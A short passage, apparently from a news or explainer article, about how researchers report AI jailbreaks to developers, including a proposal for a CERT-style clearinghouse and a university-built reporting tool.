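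Both writers have a stake in the dispute. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. Their account of the reporting process is first-hand, but it gives the researchers' side.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and alert every affected company at once. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but it works only if developers choose to respond. For now, probing for harmful answers can itself break a company's usage policy, so testers should read its reporting terms before they start.
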